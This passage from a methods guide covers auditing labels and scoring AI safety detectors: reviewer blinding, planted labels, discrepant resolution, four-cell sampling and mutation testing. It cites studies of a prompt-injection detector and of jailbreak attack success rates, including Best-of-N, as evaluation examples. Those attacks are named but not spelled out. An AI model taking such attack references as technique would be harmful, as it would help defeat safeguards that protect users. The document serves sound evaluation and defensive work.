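Some of the 18 changes may have replaced right labels with wrong ones. When two annotators labelled the same responses, their Cohen's kappa was 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). With this mix of labels, they disagreed on roughly one response in ten, so a second pass would change some labels even if it was no more accurate than the first. Every change also favoured the evaluator, because the review left out the 516 responses on which the evaluator and the label agreed. The reviewers at least couldn't see the evaluator's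 verdict, so they didn't know which answer would favour it.

Reviewers who can see the existing label may change too little. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 simulated logs of AI agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe. Unsafe logs also have labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. Two researchers checked every log along with its labels, and a third settled disagreements. They changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but made 165 changes to the detailed labels across 129 of the 497 unsafe logs.

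The small number of changes to the safe-or-unsafe labels is plausible because the program that generated the logs planned whether each one would be safe. The labels for how the agent failed are more doubtful. The audit changed this label in 67 of the unsafe logs, or 13%. When three other people independently labelled 50 unsafe logs, their choices differed from the audited labels 33% of the time. Some of those differences must be their own mistakes. But differences would also arise if the auditors had kept any label that seemed plausible, even when they would have chosen another themselves.

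Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) acknowledge the same risk in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*. They gave AI agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results, then used simple detectors to label what the agents did. One of the researchers reviewed 90 logs while seeing the automatic labels, and for 67 of them confirmed all the labels in one step. Those 67 confirmations were the only evidence that the detector for correct answers agreed with the reviewer every time. Later, two annotators who saw no labels agreed with the detector on all 40 logs in a random sample, which is much better evidence.

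Reading a detector's false alarms can also reveal wrong labels. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited the 5,000-item test set for their own detector. They had taken the labels from the source collections and templates without checking them independently. They then read a random eight of the 143 false alarms that the full detector raised but a simpler rule-based detector did not. One was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, wrongly labelled harmless. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which may break a content policy but is not a prompt injection, so no available label fit it.

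Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş stress that eight items are too few to estimate an error rate. With one wrong label out of eight, the 95% interval is about 2% to 47%. Their test set also contains many duplicates and many copies of the same text inside a standard wrapper, which leaves at most 1,286 independent groups. Copies have the same label as their source, so one mistake can appear several times. Reviewers should judge each source text once, apply any correction to all its copies, and calculate the overturn rate over source texts.

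### Items without an agreed answer

*Beyond Majority Vote* lists three reasons annotators disagree: someone overlooked information, someone entered the wrong label, or they hold different views. Arguing helps when an annotator overlooked a sentence, because the other side will quote it, but it can't settle a difference of opinion about what counts as harmful.

In a study by Adeniji and colleagues, the reviewer who saw the automatic labels disagreed with the detector on 14 of 81 logs about whether the agent had "verified" a calculation. In 12 of the 14, the detector had counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. In the other two, the agent recognised that the calculator was wrong but did not recalculate, and the reviewer counted that as verification. The two annotators who saw no labels agreed with each other on verification with a kappa of only 0.29.

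A label that most reviewers reject may still have no agreed replacement. In the study by Northcutt and colleagues, workers rejected 725 labels on film reviews marked positive or negative, but no answer had a majority for 552 of them. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they rejected 2,916 labels but agreed on the suggested replacement for only 1,428. Some of the other photographs showed both the labelled object and the suggested one, or neither. Northcutt and colleagues left items without an agreed replacement out of their corrected scores.

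An adjudicator who must label ambiguous items "harmful" or "harmless" will be nearly guessing, and the review will overturn many labels for no good reason. An "undecidable" option prevents this, but an adjudicator can also use it to avoid hard work. Requiring a reason, such as missing context or a gap in the definition, helps, as does sending a sample of the decided items to a second adjudicator. If the two regularly reach opposite verdicts on one kind of item, the definition needs revision.

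### How arguments can mislead

A skilled challenger can persuade the adjudicator to overturn a correct label. The risk grows if the team rewards challengers for overturning labels, or if one side writes much more than the other. Equal word limits help, and quotations make it easier to check each side's case against the item. The adjudicator can also record a provisional verdict after reading the item but before reading the arguments. The team can then see how often the arguments changed the verdict and, on items with a known answer, whether the change was correct.

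Language models are cheap to use as challengers, but they may share the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector and the challenger are based on the same model, which tends to read indirect requests as harmless. The challenger may argue only weakly that an indirect request is harmful, and the adjudicator will uphold the wrong label. A model that has to find harm in every item may also invent a harmful interpretation of a harmless one, such as a recipe. A challenger from a different model family is less likely to share the detector's mistakes, and a person with relevant expertise is better still for items in a specialist field.

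People can be biased too. A developer who knows that an item is an apparent miss has an incentive to relabel it "harmless", because that will raise recall. Nobody whose work depends on the score should decide the labels, even with the detector's verdicts hidden, because developers often recognise items that their detector gets wrong.

### Testing the reviewers with planted labels

The overturn rate can differ from the share of labels that are wrong, because reviewers miss some wrong labels and overturn some right ones. A team can measure both kinds of mistake by mixing in items whose correct label is already certain, some labeled correctly and some incorrectly. Reviewers should not know which items these are.

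*Adjudicator* (2025) used such a set to test a group of language-model reviewers on product categories from an online shop. The set contained 500 titles with known labelling errors and 500 with correct labels. The errors came from real data, which makes them a more realistic test than labels flipped at random. Human reviewers might notice if half the labels were wrong, so planted errors should be rarer in a set meant for them.

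Let c be the share of planted wrong labels that the reviewers overturn, and f the share of planted right labels that they overturn. If a share e of the ordinary labels is wrong, the overturn rate o on those labels will be:

o = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Solving for e gives:

e = (o − f) / (c − f)

In a hypothetical review of 1,000 labels, the reviewers overturn 12%. On planted labels, they overturn 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. The estimated share of wrong labels is therefore (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.093, or about 93 labels. The reviewers overturn about 75 of these and about 45 correct labels.

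Accepting all 120 changes would therefore reduce the share of wrong labels only from about 9% to about 6%. Suppose that a second panel, with the same error rates but independent mistakes, reviews the 120 overturned labels, and the team changes only those that both panels overturn. The team would then correct about 60 wrong labels and make about 2 right ones wrong, leaving under 4% of all labels wrong.

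The estimate is sensitive to f, because most labels are right. If the team measures c and f on 100 planted labels each, the 95% interval for the share of wrong labels runs from about 0.03 to 0.15. Increasing the planted right labels to 400 narrows it to about 0.05 to 0.13, while increasing the planted wrong labels to 400 instead hardly changes it. If o is no higher than f, the review has found no evidence of wrong labels.

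The planted errors must also be about as hard to spot as the natural ones. Flipping the label on a blatant bomb threat, for example, would make the reviewers look better than they are. If the reviewers in the example overturn 80% of planted errors but only 50% of natural ones, the true share of wrong labels is 0.07 / 0.45 = 0.156, not 0.093. Overturn rates may also differ between labels that say "harmful" and labels that say "harmless", so the team should plant both kinds of error and calculate e for each.

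A low overturn rate can't be interpreted without knowing c, the share of wrong labels that reviewers catch. In the ATBench audit, reviewers changed 5 of 1,000 safe-or-unsafe labels. If they never overturned a right label, there were originally about 6 wrong labels if they caught nine in ten, and about 50 if they caught only one in ten.

Planted labels can also test whether the adjudicator is blind. The team runs the same items twice with different adjudicators, giving each item the right label once and the wrong label once, so that the challenger and the defender swap sides. With perfect blinding and equally persuasive roles, the label should not affect the verdict. In the example, adjudicators would reach the right verdict on 80% of items, the wrong one on 5% and "undecidable" on the remaining 15%, whichever label an item started with. If verdicts tend to shift toward an item's starting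 label, the adjudicators may have worked out which side was defending it, or the defender may benefit from having the last word.

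## Recomputing precision and recall and reporting them

After a label review, the team recalculates precision and recall from the corrected labels. The results depend heavily on which items the reviewers saw. Reviewing only the items on which the detector and the label disagree takes the least work, because there are few of them and one of the two must be wrong about each. However, corrections from such a review can only raise precision and recall or leave them unchanged.

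### Why reviewing only disagreements flatters the detector

In the invented running example, the detector disagrees with the labels on 30 of the 1,000 items. Suppose reviewers decide that 2 of its 10 false positives are harmful and 8 of its 20 misses are harmless. The 2 become true positives and the 8 become true negatives, so both scores rise:

- precision = 182/190 = 0.958, up from 0.947
- recall = 182/194 = 0.938, up from 0.90

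If reviewers overturn x of the false positives and y of the misses, precision becomes (180 + x)/190 and recall becomes (180 + x)/(200 + x − y). Increasing x or y cannot lower either score. Only relabeling some of the 970 items where the detector and the label agree could lower them, and nobody has reviewed those items.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* warns against it, noting that even settling disagreements by coin toss would improve the apparent agreement. In the running example, tossing a coin for each of the 30 disagreements would overturn 5 false positives and 10 misses on average. Precision would then be 185/190 = 0.974 and recall 185/195 = 0.949, both higher than after the careful review.

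Reviewing only the cases where two labels disagree can inflate recall, even if the reviewer is perfect. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, a new test catches 44 of 51 patients who have a disease, a recall of 86.3%. Measured against an older, imperfect test, its recall is 40 of 44, or 90.9%. When a flawless third test settles the nine cases on which the two tests disagree, the new test's measured recall rises to 45 of 46, or 97.8%. This figure leaves out six patients with the disease whom both tests missed, because the third test was used only on disagreements.

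Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) point out in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that the original scores can be too low, in which case reviewing disagreements may bring them closer to the truth by raising them. But a team that has reviewed only disagreements can't tell whether its scores started too low or too high.

Teams can still learn from disagreements without changing the scores. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, reports the results of extra tests on disputed samples that had enough fluid left, but does not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

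Other one-sided corrections are harder to recognise. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* also counts the Laya classifier's answer as correct if it matches either of two labellers, which raises accuracy from 86.9% to 88.0%. Under this rule, adding a second labeller can never lower accuracy. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a benchmark for inferring facts about a speaker from text, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's disagreements with the original labels to choose items for human relabelling, then scored Claude on the result. The selected items include many of Claude's mistakes as well as mistakes in the original labels, so the bias could go either way. *WhoSaidIt* acknowledges the possible circularity.

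### Sampling all four cells

The remedy is to review a random sample from every cell, including the two in which the detector and the label agree. Hawkins and colleagues worked out the estimates for this design. For each cell, let n be the number of items, m the number reviewed and h the number that reviewers judge harmful. Then:

- estimated harmful items in the cell, H = n × h / m
- precision = (H for true positives + H for false positives) / all flagged items
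- recall = (H for true positives + H for false positives) / (sum of H over all four cells)

In the running example, the team has already reviewed all 30 disagreements. It now reviews 60 of the 180 true positives and finds that 6 are harmless. It also reviews 158 of the 790 true negatives and finds that 8 are harmful.

| Cell under the original labels | Items | Reviewed | Judged harmful | Estimated harmful |
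|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 180 | 60 | 54 | 162 |
| False positives | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Misses | 20 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| True negatives | 790 | 158 | 8 | 40 |

The detector flags 190 items, including an estimated 164 of the 216 harmful ones, so precision is 164/190 = 0.863 and recall is 164/216 = 0.759. Both are below the pass thresholds of 0.90 for precision and 0.85 for recall. About 68 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, 58 of them in cells where the detector and the label agreed. Although the labels were about 93% accurate, their errors had raised measured recall by 0.14.

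Sampling every cell can also raise a score. In a worked example by Hawkins and colleagues, a medical test's recall was 90% when judged by an imperfect reference test and 95.6% after they sampled all four cells.

The estimates assume that the reviewers' verdicts are correct, which is a strong assumption for the last cell. Even if every label were right, reviewers who wrongly overturn 5% of correct labels would overturn about eight of 158. A second panel should therefore check the eight items before anyone scales them up to 40. The example assumes that this panel upholds all eight verdicts.

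An alternative is to measure the labeller's overall error rates and correct the scores with a formula. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tested this kind of correction on statistical patterns in online conversations that language models had labelled. In 56% of the 441 combinations where the correction was possible, it moved the result further from the one based on the reference labels. The formula handles random mistakes well but magnifies mistakes that follow a pattern. Sampling by cell measures label errors separately for items the detector flagged and items it passed, so it doesn't assume that mistakes are random.

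### How certain the corrected scores are

Most of the uncertainty in recall comes from the last cell, where each harmful item found represents five. Reviewers found 8 harmful items among the 158 they checked there, which is 5.1%, with a 95% interval of about 2.6% to 9.7%. The cell could therefore contain 20 to 76 harmful items, which puts recall between 164/252 = 0.65 and 164/196 = 0.84. This range is slightly too wide because the calculation doesn't account for the reviewers having seen a fifth of the cell.

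The range also leaves out uncertainty in the other cells and in which items ended up in the suite. The standard error that Hawkins and colleagues derive includes both, and gives an interval for recall of roughly 0.66 to 0.86. Precision depends mainly on the 60 true positives, and uncertainty in that sample puts it between about 0.77 and 0.91. Each interval just reaches its threshold, so the review does not prove that the detector fails on either measure alone. But the detector has to meet both thresholds to pass, so its true precision and recall would both need to be near the top of their intervals.

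More reviews help most in the cell that causes the uncertainty. Reviewing the other 120 true positives would settle the detector's precision on this suite but barely narrow the interval for recall. Doubling the sample of true negatives to 316 would narrow that interval to about 0.68 to 0.82 if 16 of them proved harmful. Hess, Shardell and colleagues, in *Methods and recommendations for evaluating and reporting a new diagnostic test*, strongly recommend calculating the necessary sample size in advance.

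Finding no harmful items in a sample can still leave recall very uncertain. If reviewers check m items and find none harmful, the true harmful share could still be as high as about 3/m at 95% confidence, or 1.9% for 158 items. That would be up to 15 items in the running example's last cell, and up to 19,000 in live traffic with a million passed messages. If the detector had caught 1,000 harmful messages in that traffic, its recall could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

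### Reviewing the most suspicious labels first

Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to find likely label errors. Similar tools train a model on the data and rank the labels by how suspicious they look. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many of these tools on image and tabular data. For each tool, reviewers checked the most suspicious labels, up to the total number of wrong labels in the data, and corrected every error among them. The study then measured the share of wrong labels left. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and 35 of them are among the 50 most suspicious, 15 of the 50 wrong labels are left, or 30%.

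No method was best in every case. The most reliable one averaged the model's predicted probabilities over all rounds of training and compared the probability of the given label with that of the most likely alternative. This needs only one training run. Confident learning, a well-known older method, usually trains several models so that each can score items it was not trained on, but Pickler and colleagues found that doing this did not consistently help other methods. They did not test the methods on text, so the ranking may differ for safety labels.

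A ranking helps reviewers find wrong labels, but the overturn rate among the most suspicious items is a poor guide to the rate among the rest. Reviewers can therefore combine a ranking with random sampling. Suppose they split the 158 reviews in the last cell between the two methods. They check the 79 most suspicious true negatives and find 31 harmful items, then check a random 79 of the other 711 and find one, which counts as nine in the estimate. The estimated total is again 40 harmful items, and recall lies between about 0.64 and 0.79. The interval is only a little narrower than before because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 711 lower-ranked items.

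The ranking model, like a challenger, should come from a different model family than the detector. Models from the same family share some mistakes, and wrong labels that match those mistakes will end up near the bottom of the list.

Items can also be divided by whether their labellers agree. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for judging when a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished talking, has labels from two sources. A listener's checks suggest that the labels are 99.3% accurate where the sources agree, which is 62.3% of the test set, and 93.5% accurate on the rest. Weighting each figure by its share of the test set gives an overall label accuracy of 97.1%. A model that scored much higher than this would be matching the labels' mistakes. Listening again showed that the listener had been wrong about three of the 197 clips checked.

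*SynthAVE* (2026) checked only items on which two methods of labelling product data agreed. An expert overturned 12 of 400 labels (3.0%), all of them among the 300 items on which the second method's models had disagreed with each other. The models were unanimous on the other 100. The 3.0% rate would therefore apply to the whole dataset only if the models had disagreed on three-quarters of the items where the two methods agreed. For a detector, it would make sense to take a larger sample of the true negatives that divided the labellers, as long as the unanimous ones are sampled too.

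### A recall estimate that depends on 13 items

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026), a study of Sigma security rules, used almost the same method as the running example. These rules are patterns that raise an alert when a computer's logs match them. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops it from alerting in certain cases. Dhananjeyan and U wrote a program that sorts 8,234 past edits to a public collection of rules and flags those that narrowed a rule. Dhananjeyan then judged 120 edits by hand, without seeing the maintainers' explanations. The table leaves out 27 that he could not decide.

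| Program's verdict | Edits | Decided by hand | Judged to be narrowing | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed the rule | 1,642 | 58 | 48 | 1,359 |
| Rewrote exclusions, no net change | 354 | 9 | 3 | 118 |
| Added coverage together with an exclusion | 73 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Withdrew exclusions | 304 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Did not change exclusions | 5,861 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Precision is 48/58 = 0.828, with a 95% interval of 0.711 to 0.904. Recall is about 1,359/(1,359 + 133) = 0.911. Recall uses scaled counts because the hand-checked edits alone would give 48/52, or 0.923, which would depend on how many edits Dhananjeyan chose to check from each group.

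The last row is the weak point. If one of its 13 sampled edits had been a narrowing, it would have represented about 450 missed edits and reduced recall to 0.70. Finding none in 13 is compatible with a rate of up to 23%, or more than 1,300 missed edits, which would put recall below 0.5. A rate that high is unlikely for edits that didn't change the exclusions, but the sample can't rule it out. Dhananjeyan and U don't give an overall interval for recall, saying it would imply more precision than the design supports.

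The 27 undecided edits add to the uncertainty. The program had flagged 8 of them, so precision in the sample could be anywhere from 48/66 = 0.73 to 56/66 = 0.85, depending on what those 8 were. The developers also corrected the program after drawing the sample, and one of the sampled edits illustrates a fault they fixed, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### Correcting other results with precision and recall

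You can also use measured precision and recall to correct a classifier's other results. If a classifier puts 100 incidents in a category with a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.60, about 30 of them belong there, and the category's true total is about 30/0.60 = 50. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* makes this kind of correction, allowing for uncertainty, to rank types of security risk by how often they occur.

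The audit found that precision varied between categories, from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which store text as numbers so that AI systems can search it. A single overall precision would have hidden this. At one point the report claims that low precision leads to large upward corrections, but correcting for low precision lowers a count, and only correcting for low recall raises it.

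The audit relied on assumptions where it had no measurements. All 323 hand checks of precision were on incidents from software vulnerability databases. For the 342 incidents from a database of wider AI harms, which had no such checks, the model started from an average precision of 50%. For 16 of the 20 categories, it also started by assuming that the classifier found only about 1% of such harms, which, taken literally, multiplies a count by 100.

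Correcting a classifier's counts cannot show how common a category is if the classifier never assigns it. According to the report, the classifier behind the ranking never assigned the label "out of scope", although about 38% of the incidents in the hand-labelled set belonged there. Its recall for that category was therefore zero, and a correction that divides by recall gives no estimate. The same problem arises when a safety detector never flags a certain kind of harm, and only a review of the items it passed can show how common that harm is.

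*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects attack success rates, which measure how often an attack gets a language model to comply with a harmful request. A judge model usually decides which responses count as successes. People checked 6,642 responses that one judge had marked as harmful, and the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. This correction moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest in the study's highlighted comparison. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, and each attempt is another chance for a false alarm.

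This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the successful attacks that the judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had marked as safe. Adding them could change the ranking of the attacks again. In an invented example, a judge marks 60 responses to attack A as harmful with a precision of 0.50, and 40 responses to attack B with a precision of 0.90. The corrected counts are 30 and 36, so B looks stronger. If the judge's recall was 0.60 for A and 0.90 for B, the true counts were 50 and 40, so A was stronger.

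Multiplying by precision can also overcorrect when the judge flags several responses to the same request. If each flag has a 25% chance of being right, independently of the others, five flags give a 76% chance that at least one response is harmful. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

The study reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, which would give the judge an overall precision of 22%, but it prints the percentages the other way round, as 78% harmful. Its remark that responses became rarer towards the harmful end of the rating scale supports the lower figure. The title refers to the accuracy of other judges, which was close to chance on these responses. Those judges would probably do better on a model's full output, because the researchers had removed everything that the first judge marked as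 safe, including most plain refusals.

### Rerunning the mutants on corrected labels

New labels also change the results of mutation testing, so the team has to run the mutants again. It can do this with only the reviewed items. Each reviewed item gets a weight of n/m, which is 3 for the true positives, 5 for the true negatives and 1 for the disagreements. To estimate how many harmful items another detector catches, the team adds up the weights of the reviewed harmful items that detector flags.

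By this method, 156 of the word list's 186 flags are correct, for a precision of 0.839 and a recall of 156/216 = 0.722. The word list now fails the pass criterion, but so does the real detector, with a precision of 0.863 and a recall of 0.759. Their scores are still close because better labels don't make up for items missing from the suite.

A mutation run also requires an original that passes, and the detector currently fails. The team can use the paired test instead until it has improved the detector.

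Corrected labels can change the results of that test too. The mutant with one deleted rule missed 8 items that the original had caught, and the paired test killed it with p = 0.008. Suppose a review finds that 3 of those 8 items were harmless. The mutant then misses only 5 harmful items that the original caught, so the p-value rises to 2/2⁵ = 0.0625 and the mutant survives. It also raises 3 fewer false alarms than the original. The team should review every item whose label could affect whether a mutant is killed, because a random sample could miss most of these 8.

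To fill the gap that the word list exposed, the team adds 50 harmful items written in ordinary words and 50 harmless items containing alarming words. Reviewers check every new label. The detector flags 40 of the harmful items and 5 of the harmless ones, while the word list flags 5 harmful items and 45 harmless ones.

| Labels and items | Detector: precision | Detector: recall | Word list: precision | Word list: recall |
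|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.935 | 0.870 |
| Corrected labels | 0.863 | 0.759 | 0.839 | 0.722 |
| Corrected labels and 100 new items | 0.868 | 0.767 | 0.682 | 0.605 |

The detector now clearly does more than match words, but it still falls short of the criterion. The gap between the detector and the word list in the last row depends on how many new items the team added, and adding 500 would have widened it further. Results on the new items alone show the difference more directly. The detector's precision on them is 40/45 = 0.89 and its recall is 0.80, while the word list scores 0.10 on both.

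### Which check to run first

After scoring trivial detectors, the team should review a small sample of labels from all four cells before working on mutants. If the review shows that the detector probably fails, the team would do better to improve the detector. If the labels look sound, the team can run the mutants, repair the suite, and then do the full label review on the final set of items. A full review before the repair would miss the items that the repair adds. Finally, the team should rerun the mutants on the corrected labels.

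This order puts the time-consuming human work near the end, when the suite has stopped changing. If the labels came from the detector's own model family, the team has reason to do the full review earlier, because the labels and the detector are likely to share mistakes. For a rule-based detector with carefully made labels, the team can run the mutants before even the small review, since a script can run them all in minutes.

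Neither check can replace the other. With label review alone, the team in the running example would have learned that the detector scores 0.863 and 0.759, but not that a word list scores nearly the same. If it had only tested broken variants and repaired the suite, it would have judged every version by the original labels and still believed that the detector passed.

The results of each check can also guide the other. If a mutant scores higher than the original, the items on which they differ may be mislabeled. If several overturned true negatives concern the same subject, such as immigration threats, the suite probably needs more items on that subject, and the team can add a mutant that ignores it.

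The checks need repeating when the detector changes, even if each change is small. In the Sigma collection, the program counted 1,642 edits that narrowed a rule and only 304 that withdrew an exclusion. An estimated 86.7% of the exclusions were still in place three years later. Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exclusions last because they silence the alerts that might have prompted someone to reconsider them. Safety detectors may accumulate exemptions in the same way, since users complain about false alarms more than about misses.

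### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to recalculate the scores and to judge how far to trust them. A report on a detector should include:

- **The frozen suite.** Give the hash of the items and labels, the definition of harm, the pass criterion, and every later change with its reason.
- **Trivial detectors.** Give their precision and recall next to the real detector's.
- **Mutants.** State the kill rule, the number of mutants per operator, each exclusion with its proof, and each survivor with its diagnosis.
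- **Reviewed labels.** For each cell, state how many items there were, how many the reviewers saw and how the team chose them.
- **Overturns in both directions.** In the example, reviewers changed 14 of 80 "harmful" labels and 10 of 168 "harmless" ones. Scaled up, these are 26 of 200 and 42 of 800.
- **Undecidable items.** Calculate the scores twice, counting these items as harmful and then as harmless.
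- **Scores before and after.** Give fractions as well as decimals, with intervals, and report added items separately.
- **The reviewers.** State who they were, whether they had worked on the detector, what they could see, and how they did on planted labels.

The FDA recommends several of the same practices for medical tests, including reporting fractions next to percentages and giving a full count of the cases planned, tested and left out. It also warns that discarding unclear results is likely to bias the scores. If four more of the 158 true negatives in the example had been undecidable, counting them as harmful would have added 20 items to the estimated harmful total and lowered recall from 0.759 to 164/236 = 0.695.

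Corrections are easier to follow when they are in a separate file. *TamilEOT* keeps its corrected verdicts in one and recalculates every later number from it, so anyone can undo a correction and see its effect. Dhananjeyan and U set a good example by reporting that one author did all the labelling and discussed 15 of the 120 edits with an AI assistant, and by identifying those 15.
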